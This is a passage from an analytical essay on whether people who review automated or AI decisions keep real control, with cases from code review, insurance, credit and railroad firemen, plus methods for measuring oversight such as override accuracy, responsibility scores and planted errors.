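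Evidence from outside the company is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI got a formal review by a person other than the author, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat the code. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% before coding agents came into use.

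In other open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with code written by people. Both findings can be true if reviewers ignore many AI-written changes and argue at length about the rest.

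### Forwarding AI output unread

Some people stop checking AI output even when they aren't under pressure to review a lot of it. *Your Coworkers Are Becoming "Meat Proxies" for AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on the term "meat proxy", which means someone who forwards AI-generated text or code without reviewing it. Many credit the term to the developer Niklas Gruhn, who complained in an August 2026 blog post about colleagues who answered his questions by pasting in a chatbot's reply. "I can talk to Claude myself," he wrote. He admitted that he had done the same to others, and asked people to read the output, check it and reply in their own words.

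Gruhn's colleagues resemble the credit officer whose click adds nothing to a loan decision, because Gruhn would have got the same answer without them. But they could have read the reply and corrected it, and their employer would presumably have been pleased. A Cigna doctor who began to read every file would have fallen far behind the others on a monthly scorecard. Meat proxies give up control they still have, whereas an employer that sets an impossible pace takes control away from even a conscientious worker.

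Many cases fall between these. A reviewer at He and colleagues' company who approved a change without comment may have been lazy, or she may have had twice as many changes to review as a year earlier and colleagues who needed them merged to meet a target. One way to find out is to give her fewer changes and see whether she comments on a larger share of them. If she does, calling her a meat proxy blames her for a problem her employer created.

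### Supervising at a higher level

Developers can approve individual steps less closely and still keep control. Rejecting a bad plan may prevent a hundred bad commands, so ten minutes spent on the plan can be more useful than an hour spent on the prompts. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this, because users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. They may sometimes reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, but they are still making the decision.

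Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents differently from beginners. In an Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber reports that this rises to more than 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of the study. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in.

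The Decoder, however, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. In a session of 50 turns, new users interrupt two or three times and experienced users four or five. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often, and people who found the agent frustrating may have left before they could become experienced. Like an override rate, an interruption rate does not show whether the interventions were right.

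Developers describe other ways of directing their attention. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents an engineer called Kai as a satisfied customer. He often leaves three or four agents running unattended, but when an agent reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he checks its work himself. He decides what to read closely based on who a mistake would affect, which is a better reason than whether he has spare time.

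Letting AI choose what a developer reads is risky. If the AI describes a change to the password check as routine tidying, she may never open it, just as a recruiter never sees the applicants whom software left off a shortlist. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites research in which people often steered or supervised the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. Steering gives a developer control over what the agent attempts, but it is less likely than independent review to reveal a mistake that she and the agent share, such as a misunderstanding of what the customer asked for.

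Many software companies already keep records that could help show whether developers are supervising at a higher level. If they are, their comments should be concentrated on changes that could do serious damage, such as those to payments or logins, and should not become rarer on busy days. They should also interrupt the agent more often when it is going wrong, as the Allegheny screeners departed more often from mistaken scores. Companies could compare the plans that developers approved with the code that the agents then wrote, because a developer who approves a sound plan has little control if the agent departs from it and nobody notices.

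The developer also needs to understand what she has approved. A company could test this by asking her to explain a recent change and repair a fault in it without the agent's help. If she can, she may have been right not to check each command. Otherwise, she will have to judge the next plan by the agent's own account of the code.

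## What the cases share and why employers keep the person

Workers in the earlier cases lost control of their decisions by different routes, and some by several at once. A dash in the table means there is no good evidence of a route, not that the route was absent.

| Case | Too little time | Penalty for departing from the system | More effort to reject than to accept | No independent information | Lost skill |
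|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British branch managers | – | Reprimands | – | – | Among their successors |
| Polish job counsellors | Reported | Fear of superiors | – | – | – |
| Spanish police | – | – | A higher rating creates work | – | – |
| UK immigration caseworkers | – | – | Only rejections need a reason | – | – |
| Cigna doctors | 1.2 seconds per claim | Scorecard of cases cleared | – | Files unopened | – |
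| naviHealth case managers | Up to 40 patients each | 1% target | – | – | – |
| Uber's reviewers in Kraków | – | – | – | No proof that they heard from three of the drivers | – |
| Uber's operator in Tempe | Two to four seconds | – | – | – | – |
| Radiation clinicians | – | – | – | – | Self-reported |
| Code reviewers | Changes tripled, reviewers grew by half | – | – | – | – |

Lack of time appears most often in these cases, but it may not be the most common route in general. Many of the cases became known because someone complained, sued or leaked a document, and reviews that take seconds per claim make a better news story than a form that takes slightly more effort to reject than to accept. The columns also leave out boredom and self-doubt. The Tempe operator had stopped watching a car that rarely failed, and some doctors in the heart-sound experiment gave up a correct first judgement after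 seeing the AI's answer.

A worker can face one of these obstacles and still keep control. Screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override a high score, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

The evidence for lost skill is the weakest. In the colonoscopy study, the doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But Margondai and colleagues point out that the study covered only 19 doctors and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. That would be odd if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

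### Reasons to keep paying

The routes explain how a worker lost control, but not why her employer still pays her even though the system now makes the decisions. Employers have several reasons to keep her, and each implies something different about her pay, her training and the number of colleagues she has. These implications are inferences from the employer's incentives, not research findings.

Sometimes the law requires a qualified person to sign, and the employer needs her licence more than her judgement. Her pay will probably stay fairly high, because only licence holders can do the job. The employer will probably pay for whatever keeps the licence valid and for little other training. Staff numbers depend on how long each signature takes, so an insurer whose doctors sign as fast as Cigna's reportedly did needs very few of them. A law that requires a signature therefore protects few jobs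 unless it also makes the signer do some work.

An employer may also keep people so that it has someone to blame. It needs only one such person per decision, so it would employ few people and train them mainly in rules that it could later accuse them of breaking. It would pay them extra only if they understood the risk. This motive is hard to prove because a sensible employer would not put it in writing. The Tempe operator became a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when an automated system failed, but Uber had hired her to brake, and blame may be a consequence of a job rather than the reason for it. British banks, by contrast, relieved branch managers of blame when they took away their control over decisions.

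If employers keep workers because customers want to deal with a person, those workers should be visible to customers. This preference cannot explain why Cigna kept its doctors, whom patients never met, but it may help explain why banks kept branch staff who no longer made lending decisions. Where it is the reason, staff numbers should follow the number of customers rather than the number of decisions, and training and pay should favor conversation and selling. Such a job lasts only as long as customers want a person there. Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat because one truck maker asked for it, then launched trucks from another maker with the seat empty.

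A person who hardly ever intervenes can still be worth her salary as insurance against a rare failure. Suppose a system has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost $10 million, and a supervisor costs $80,000 a year. The expected loss without her is $200,000 a year, so she pays for herself if she would prevent at least 40% of such failures. An employer who keeps supervisors for this reason should drill them for emergencies, pay enough to keep experienced ones, and employ enough of them to handle the worst hour rather than the average one.

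Some well-known supervisory jobs fit this description. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of more than twenty companies that were trying out generative AI, notes that operators in nuclear power and aerospace have intense but well-paid work, while people who oversee automated machines in factories often earn less. The difference may be partly because a failure in a nuclear plant costs far more than a stopped production line. Training is probably the best clue to whether an employer really wants insurance. An employer that has never tested its supervisor with simulated failures doesn't know how many real ones she would catch.

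Some jobs survive because abolishing them would mean rewriting procedures, moving the remaining duties to other people and perhaps paying severance. If this costs $150,000 and saves $50,000 a year, it takes three years to pay off, and a manager who expects to move on in two has little reason to start. Pay and staff numbers should then stay about the same, with no new training, until a merger or a recession forces a reorganisation. TSB's removal of 2,000 managers before it merged with Lloyds seems to fit this pattern, although the bank had other reasons to cut costs.

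Workers can also win the right to keep their jobs. A labour contract should hold pay at the negotiated rate and protect current workers, so that the workforce shrinks only as they retire or leave. Any training should prepare them for other work.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the fire while the engineer drove. Diesels had no fire to tend, so when American railroads began using them on their main lines in the early 1930s, they put only an engineer in the cab. Horowitz, in *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, describes how the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen reversed this. In 1935 the union threatened to strike against the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy, which then agreed to put a fireman on its diesel passenger trains.

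A national agreement of February 1937 extended the rule to mainline passenger trains and to all but the lightest locomotives in other service. The union expected the agreement to create about 700 jobs on locomotives that one man was already running. The firemen had therefore regained some of the work they had lost, as well as keeping the work they still had.

Like a worker in a nominal role, a fireman on a diesel locomotive kept his title and pay after technology had taken over his main task. His role was not nominal in the strict sense, because he had never been formally responsible for the driver's decisions. He watched the left side of the track, passed on signals and could help if something went wrong. The railroads and the union argued for half a century about whether he was needed for this work.

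Canada settled the question first, when a royal commission examined and rejected each of the union's arguments. The head-end trainman, another crew member, also rode on the left of the cab and could keep a lookout. Staff on the ground could signal directly to the engineer. If the engineer collapsed, the trainman or an automatic device could stop the train.

The commission also found that the engineer did not need a fireman's mechanical help. It based this partly on a bulletin the Canadian Pacific Railway issued in October 1956, during the dispute, which said that firemen did not have to patrol the engine or do mechanical checks. The bulletin may only have described what firemen already did. But an employer can also take duties away from a worker and then cite his lack of duties as a reason to remove him.

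The Canadian firemen went on strike in May 1958. The other rail unions gave them too little support, the trains kept running, and the strike collapsed after three days. Firemen with seniority from before April 1953 kept their jobs, but the railway would not replace them when they left.

In the United States, a presidential commission concluded in 1962 that freight and yard locomotives rarely needed a fireman for safety. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969), the commission wanted no yard locomotive to run without a fireman until it had a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver lets go. In effect, the railroads would have to replace the insurance the fireman provided. Employers used the word "featherbedding" for paying people to do unnecessary work, and Time's *An End to Featherbedding* put the number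 of jobs at stake at 40,000.

Congress prevented a national strike in 1963 by imposing compulsory arbitration for the first time. The arbitrators decided that November to eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, with both union members of the panel dissenting, as The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a panel the president appointed when the dispute resumed, quotes the arbitrators' reasoning. They found no evidence that firemen were "paid to do nothing" and thought firemen clearly performed useful services. But they judged the work not essential, because a brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight train too.

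By 1970 the railroads had cut 18,000 firemen's jobs and claimed to have saved more than $1 billion. About 20,000 firemen remained. Some worked on passenger trains, which the award did not cover, and others held jobs that state "full-crew" laws required. The union wanted many of the lost jobs back. It presented statistics linking the cuts to accidents, and medical testimony about the strain on engineers who worked without a fireman. The railroads replied that restoring all 18,000 jobs would raise the annual cost of firemen to $412 million, about two-thirds of their net operating income in 1969.

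The union also argued that firemen were a source of trained men to promote to engineer, and that cutting their jobs had left the railroads short of engineers. British banks had a similar problem when clerks stopped learning to lend. Emergency Board No. 177 was not persuaded that the railroads needed to restore the jobs. It wanted them to protect the firemen they had but hire no new ones, and it recommended training staff for promotion to engineer or conductor. A later agreement, published by the SMART Union, let a fireman keep his right to take the promotion exam if he had missed it because of illness or the company's demands.

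In 1985, another presidential panel recommended eliminating the last 5,000 or so railroad firemen's jobs as the workers holding them left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The railroads had finished replacing steam locomotives 26 years earlier.

The firemen's long decline is roughly what a labour contract should produce, except that the 1963 award sped it up. Their success depended on their power to stop the country's trains. It ended much sooner in Canada because the trains there ran without them. Few credit officers or claims reviewers could make a comparable threat, but other rail workers did use that power. Time reported that the Southern Pacific's telegraphers had won a virtual guarantee of work until death or retirement, although a ruling about another railroad soon set a less favourable precedent. According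 to Progressive Railroading, the president of the United Transportation Union, which the firemen's union had joined in 1969, said in the early 2000s that a new contract guaranteed members would not lose their jobs to new technology.

### Why better AI can mean less effort

An employer who keeps a person as insurance needs her to stay alert, and a more reliable system can make that harder. Athey and colleagues adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to study this problem. In their version, an AI finds the employer's best option with probability E, without effort. A worker has probability e of learning what the options are worth, and raising e takes more effort. If the AI has authority over the decision, her findings matter only when it fails to find an answer, which happens with probability 1 − E.

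Suppose her effort costs her e²/2 and getting her own favourite option is worth b to her. She then chooses

e = (1 − E)·b,

so she tries less as the AI improves. The employer's expected payoff, as a share of what its best option is worth, is

E + (1 − E)·e·α,

where α is the share of that value that it gets from the worker's favourite.

If b is 1 and α is 0.8, a worker without AI always finds an answer, and the employer gets 0.8. An AI that succeeds half the time cuts her effort to 0.5 and the employer's payoff to 0.7. The AI has to succeed 75% of the time before the employer's payoff returns to 0.8.

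Athey and colleagues conclude that some employers would do better with an AI that is less reliable than the best available. They also describe an "antagonistic AI" for jobs where the worker has the final say. The employer biases it towards options the worker dislikes, so she works harder to avoid having to rely on it.

Giving her the final say is a less perverse way to encourage effort. She can choose her own favourite whenever she finds it, and her effort rises to (1 − E·β)·b, where β is the share of her favourite's value that she gets from the AI's choice. If E and β are both 0.5 and b is 1, her effort is 0.75 instead of 0.5. But if the AI's choice suits her almost as well as her own, she still has little reason to look for anything better.

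The numerical example is favorable to the worker because she never fails without AI. If b is 0.5 instead, she finds an answer on her own only half the time, and the employer's payoff rises steadily from 0.4 as the AI improves. Deliberately choosing a worse AI therefore makes sense only where people would be very good at the job without AI.

The model also assumes that the employer wants the worker's effort. This is true if the employer keeps her to catch failures, but a firm that needs only a licensed signature loses nothing when she stops trying, as long as she keeps signing.

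### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people try less when they have better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software engineering job, judging applicants only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew which applicants were above the threshold. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

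Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, or no AI. He told them how accurate their AI was, and they practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. The recruiters made the final decision in every group, so the experiment does not test what happens when the AI makes it. The table gives the results after adjusting for differences between recruiters.

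| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference too large to put down to chance. The difference in correct decisions was only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua's claim that the better AI led to worse decisions rests on another measure, a score from 1 to 10 that also reflected the recruiters' confidence. The group with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a result at the edge of statistical significance.

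The experiment only partly supports the model of Athey and colleagues, in which any AI reduces effort. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 50% longer on each application than those with no AI, perhaps because they needed time to compare its recommendation with their own view. An AI of doubtful accuracy can apparently make people work harder than they would without one.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes from the same figures that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. Recruiters using the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations, but they were right only 74% of the time. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He points out that the instructions gave the better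 AI warmer praise as well as a higher percentage, so the wording could have caused the effect.

Collins is probably right about this task, because the recruiters had little to add. They could not interview anyone and had only a few facts from each application. Even those who had read that their AI was right more than 99% of the time went against it in about 15% of cases, almost always for the worse. The perfect AI raised the share of correct decisions by 17 percentage points among less experienced recruiters, but by only 11 among experienced ones, who were more inclined to trust their own judgement. The experienced recruiters gained more than the others from the 75% AI.

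An employer might still want recruiters because a person might notice that a résumé was too well tailored. Dell'Acqua mentions websites that help applicants tailor a résumé to get past screening software. The recruiters in the experiment lacked this kind of independent information. An hour of freelance work also reveals little about effort in a permanent job, where recruiters have more time to get bored but a bad hire may cause the recruiter problems later.

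### What happens to pay

Workers who lose their decisions to automation but keep their jobs may still see their pay change. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks automation removes. When it removes the simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. If it removes the expert tasks instead, more people can do what is left, so employment can grow while pay falls.

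In the United States, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work 40 years ago. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, but they still had to solve the difficult problems. Their wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%. Software also took over the inventory clerks' tracking and pricing calculations, which had required training, and left them with counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%.

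Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18%. They estimated expertise from descriptions of each job's tasks, treating rare, specialised words as a sign of expert work.

When a scoring system appraises the borrower and a credit officer only clicks "approve", she has lost her expert task, as the inventory clerks did. More people could do her job, so her pay should fall. A doctor who signs an insurer's denials has also lost an expert task, but his pay may not fall, because only someone with a medical licence can replace him. A union contract can also keep pay from falling. The doctor's job description may not change either, since on paper he still assesses whether treatment is medically necessary. A measure based on such descriptions would then show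 no loss of expertise.

### Why payroll figures cannot reveal nominal roles

Surveys disagree on how many people use AI at work. Margondai and colleagues cite one from late 2025 in which 21% of American workers said AI did at least some of their work, while *Humans in the Loop* reports that about half said in January 2026 that they used it. Use had probably grown a little between the surveys, but the wording of the questions may account for more of the gap. Neither figure shows who makes the decisions, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email and someone who approves a thousand automated refusals a day both count as users.

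*Humans in the Loop* describes companies where professional and technical workers increasingly oversaw AI output instead of producing the work themselves. Some of these jobs involved tedious checking, while others took skill to interpret information and find faults. The companies had chosen to experiment with generative AI, so they may be unlike most employers. Margondai and colleagues describe the shift from producing work to checking it as barely visible in labour-market data so far. It may still be rare, or the data may not capture it.

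Average pay would hide even a substantial change. If 10% of the people in an occupation slipped into nominal roles and earned 5% less as a result, average pay in the occupation would fall by 0.5%, less than an ordinary annual raise. There is also no reason to expect pay to change in the same way everywhere. A legal duty to sign can keep pay high, a wish for a friendly face may lower it, and the cost of reorganising may keep it unchanged for years. Any of this can also happen to workers with real authority, so pay alone does not prove whether workers have kept control.

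An economist looking only at railroad payrolls could have made the same mistake. Around 1960, American railroads had finished replacing steam locomotives with diesels but still employed tens of thousands of firemen at union-negotiated rates. The economist could have concluded that diesel had hardly affected the fireman's job. She would have had to ride in the cab and watch him work to see that it had.

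## How to tell a nominal role from real augmentation

An employer's own software often records when a reviewer opened a case, what she looked at and what she decided. These records can help answer the four questions about a worker's control, which concern her information, time, freedom to refuse and effect on outcomes.

### From questions to measurements

The software's logs show how long each decision took, but an average can mislead. Suppose a reviewer decides 100 cases in 200 minutes. She may have skimmed each for two minutes, or she may have approved 90 in five seconds each and studied the other ten for about 19 minutes each. The average is two minutes either way, but she does not control a decision she approves in five seconds. Logs can also overstate attention, since a file may stay open while she is at lunch.

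An employer can measure a reviewer's access to independent evidence by counting the cases in which she used information the system did not have, such as what an applicant told her by phone or a document that arrived later. The employer should also check whether she could have obtained such information in the other cases, because a reviewer who can phone applicants but rarely needs to has more control than one who cannot contact them.

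To check whether overriding the system puts reviewers at a disadvantage, the employer can use the logs to compare how long it takes to accept a decision and to override one. Personnel records show whether people who often overrode the system got worse appraisals or smaller bonuses than colleagues whose decisions were equally good. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that where the employer measures how many cases people complete, oversight is real only if overriding doesn't harm their careers. But if everyone is too afraid to override, the records contain no one to compare, and the employer has to ask staff in confidence.

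The effect on outcomes is the hardest to measure, because the employer has to know which decisions were right. If a bank refuses a loan, it cannot tell whether the applicant would have defaulted. One solution is to have experts decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the system's or the reviewer's decisions. Where mistakes do little harm, the employer can instead accept the system's recommendations automatically in a random share of cases and compare the results with those of cases that a person reviewed.

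### Why an override rate needs an accuracy rate

Suppose a system recommends approval or refusal in 1,000 cases a month and is wrong in 50 of them. Three reviewers each handle a month like this.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 50 |
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 56 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 30 | 70 |

With only two possible answers, a right override removes an error and a wrong one adds an error. The number left is therefore

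50 − right overrides + wrong overrides.

Reviewer A corrects two of the 50 errors and adds eight, leaving 56. Reviewer B corrects 30 and adds ten, leaving 30. B and C both have an override rate of 4%, but B removes a net 20 errors while C adds a net 20.

A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of her overrides are right. Reviewer A fails this test because only two of her ten overrides were right. She does have some skill, since ten random overrides would have caught an average of 0.5 wrong recommendations. But when 95% of recommendations are right, even a reviewer who is four times better than chance at spotting the wrong ones can add more errors than she corrects.

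The threshold changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If failing to investigate a report of child abuse does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary visit, a screener who overrides the system to investigate needs to be right only a little more than once in 11 times.

When a system is nearly always right, a good reviewer will seldom override it. If two of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer makes two overrides, a rate of 0.2%. A reviewer who makes 40 must be wrong on at least 38 of them. In general, a reviewer who overrides more than twice as many recommendations as there are errors will leave more errors than the system made. A manager who sets a minimum override rate to prove that reviewers are paying attention could therefore make the decisions worse.

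One month is also too short to judge Reviewer A. Even if half her overrides were right in the long run, she would get two or fewer out of ten right in about one month out of 18. The employer needs many more overrides before it can draw a conclusion about her, and collecting them takes longer if she rarely overrides.

### How much of the outcome depends on the person

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University proposed a measure of a person's influence that does not require anyone to know which decisions were right. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's information and output are known. As a formula, it is

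H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where Z is the final decision and Y is everything the machine took in and produced. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a decision that goes one way with probability p and the other way with probability 1 − p, it is

H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The ratio is therefore 0 if the machine's information and output determine the decision, and 1 if they don't help predict it.

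For example, suppose a system recommends approval half the time and refusal half the time, and a reviewer departs from it at random in 1% of cases. Someone who hasn't seen the recommendation can only guess the final decision, so H(Z) is 1. Someone who has seen it can predict the decision correctly 99% of the time, which leaves an uncertainty, and a score for the reviewer, of about 0.08. If she departs at random in 20% of cases, her score rises to about 0.72. In both cases the score is higher than the share of decisions she changes, because the chance of an override makes every decision less predictable.

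This reviewer could be deciding at random, so the measure captures her influence and not her skill. If the overrides in the earlier example were spread evenly over approvals and refusals, Reviewers B and C would both score about 0.24, although B's overrides improved the decisions and C's made them worse. A reviewer who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation would know her decision.

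A reviewer also scores 0 on this measure if she decides by a rule that uses only the machine's data, even if the rule changes many outcomes. For example, if she refused every applicant under 25 and the system had recorded the applicants' ages, anyone with its data and recommendations could predict all her decisions. Douer and Meyer want to measure what the person contributes that the machine could not, so their score is most useful for finding out whether she has independent information.

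A careful worker can have a low responsibility score. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the person and the machine each have their own evidence, share the same goals and make the best use of both sets of evidence. The person's responsibility falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart. A conscientious person who knows the machine is that much better follows it most of the time.

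People may defer less than they should. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which 60 students played quality inspectors. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle on a screen, while a red or green square showed a system's verdict. Half the students had a harder version of the task. When these students used a system that classified 87% of items correctly, their best strategy would have given them a responsibility of 12%, but they took on 46%. Judged by influence alone, they were far from human wallpaper, but they were worse at telling good items from defective ones than the system was by itself, and would have done better to follow the square every time.

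To calculate the score for a real job, an employer needs many decisions made under stable conditions. The method ignores time pressure, and a reviewer who is still learning has no single score. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) calls its analysis an initial step towards using the measure on real systems.

### Planted errors

An employer can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by attaching wrong recommendations to cases whose right answer it knows and mixing those cases into the ordinary queue. Anthropic did this in an experiment with permission prompts, replacing a harmless command with a dangerous one.

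The share of errors that reviewers catch is better evidence of real augmentation than how busy or confident they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

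Planting different kinds of errors can show why a reviewer misses them. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the person can identify them and whether she has an effective way to intervene. Suppose a loan reviewer catches an income figure that contradicts a payslip in the file but misses that a business has closed, which only a phone call would reveal. She probably needs time to make calls rather than training in reading files. If she notices an error and still approves the loan, the employer should ask what she expected to happen if she objected.

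A worker who rejects every recommendation will catch every planted error, so the employer also has to check how often she rejects correct ones. The employer must also plant enough errors to estimate her catch rate accurately. If she catches 15 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

Planting that many errors can change her behaviour. If two of every 1,000 real recommendations are wrong, adding 20 makes errors 11 times as common, and she may become more alert than usual. Spreading the 20 over a year would avoid this, but the employer would have to wait a year for the result.

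Planted errors also use up reviewers' time, and the employer must intercept them before they take effect so that a fake refusal never reaches a real patient. Reviewers may resent the deception. The employer can reduce this by announcing that it runs such tests and using the results to improve working conditions instead of punishing individuals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in training, where reviewers can expect them.

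The hardest part is inventing errors like those the system makes. Past mistakes are a good source, but only if somebody noticed them. Laboratory results are no substitute for testing people at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or theory, with little about how people oversee AI in their jobs.

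### Judgements recorded before the AI's answer

Another test is to have the reviewer record her own decision in a random sample of cases before she sees the AI's answer, and her final decision afterward. The employer can then see how often she changes her mind and, once it knows the right answers, whether she was right to.

Suppose she does this for 200 cases. She and the AI are both right in 160, only the AI is right in 24, and only she is right in 16. After seeing the AI's answer, she adopts it in 22 of the 24 cases where only the AI was right, but also in 12 of the 16 where only she was right.

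| | Right decisions out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 176 | 88% |
| AI alone | 184 | 92% |
| Reviewer after seeing the AI's answer | 186 | 93% |

She initially disagreed with the AI in 20% of cases, but her override rate is only 3%. She improves slightly on the AI alone, but she also gives up 12 correct judgements. No one could tell from the override rate alone that she had ever made them.

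This takes longer than an ordinary review, so checking a sample is more practical than checking every case. It also changes the behavior it measures, because a reviewer who has to commit to an answer first may think harder than usual, or may rush because she knows the AI's answer is coming. The employer should not assume that the procedure will improve her final decisions, since doctors in the heart-sound experiment who judged first did no better overall.

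For a fair test, the reviewer needs the original documents instead of an AI-written summary. If the AI selected her cases, she also needs some that it left out.

### Customer-support agents who could ignore suggestions

One of the best candidates for real augmentation is an AI assistant that a large American software company gave its customer-support agents, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered small businesses' technical questions by chat. The assistant followed each conversation, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore, and they remained responsible for the conversation.

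*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) analysed three million chats by 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom received an AI assistant. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in an agent's work after she received it with the change over the same months for agents who didn't have it yet. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15%, a gain of 0.3 on an average of about two. On average, the share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction changed little.

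The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth did not become more productive, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Managers had chosen who got the assistant first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small pilot with random assignment had similar results.

On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions, by copying them or typing something very similar. This shows that they were choosing what to use, but it doesn't amount to an override rate of 62%, since a suggestion might be just a friendly phrase, and ignoring it did not reverse a decision. Agents also had independent information, because they knew the product and could ask the customer what was wrong during chats that lasted about 40 minutes. Bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay and usually depended on both speed and the share of problems solved,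 which gave agents a reason to ignore a quick but useless suggestion. Cigna's scorecard, which counted completed cases, gave its doctors no such reason.

When technical faults cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant for some months still finished chats faster than before they got it. The improvement was clearest among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. This suggests that the agents had learned from the assistant rather than lost skill, although the outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

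The most skilled agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats had fallen slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these agents may have found it easier to accept an adequate reply than to write a better one. If that continued, they would still be free to ignore the assistant but would do so less and less often.

The productivity gain may not carry over to other companies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help solve more of the customers' problems. The AI also disrupted the work of the best agents.

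### Whether people and AI do better together

The customer-support study did not test how well the assistant would have done without the agents. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, yielded 370 comparisons.

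Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from different tasks by expressing the differences in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. For most of these tasks, then, an employer that cared only about performance would have done better to use either people or AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues call the gain over people working alone "human augmentation", regardless of who controls the decision. A credit officer who copied a score more accurate than her own judgement would count as augmented, although her role would be nominal. The figure of 0.64 is therefore not evidence that people in these experiments had real authority.

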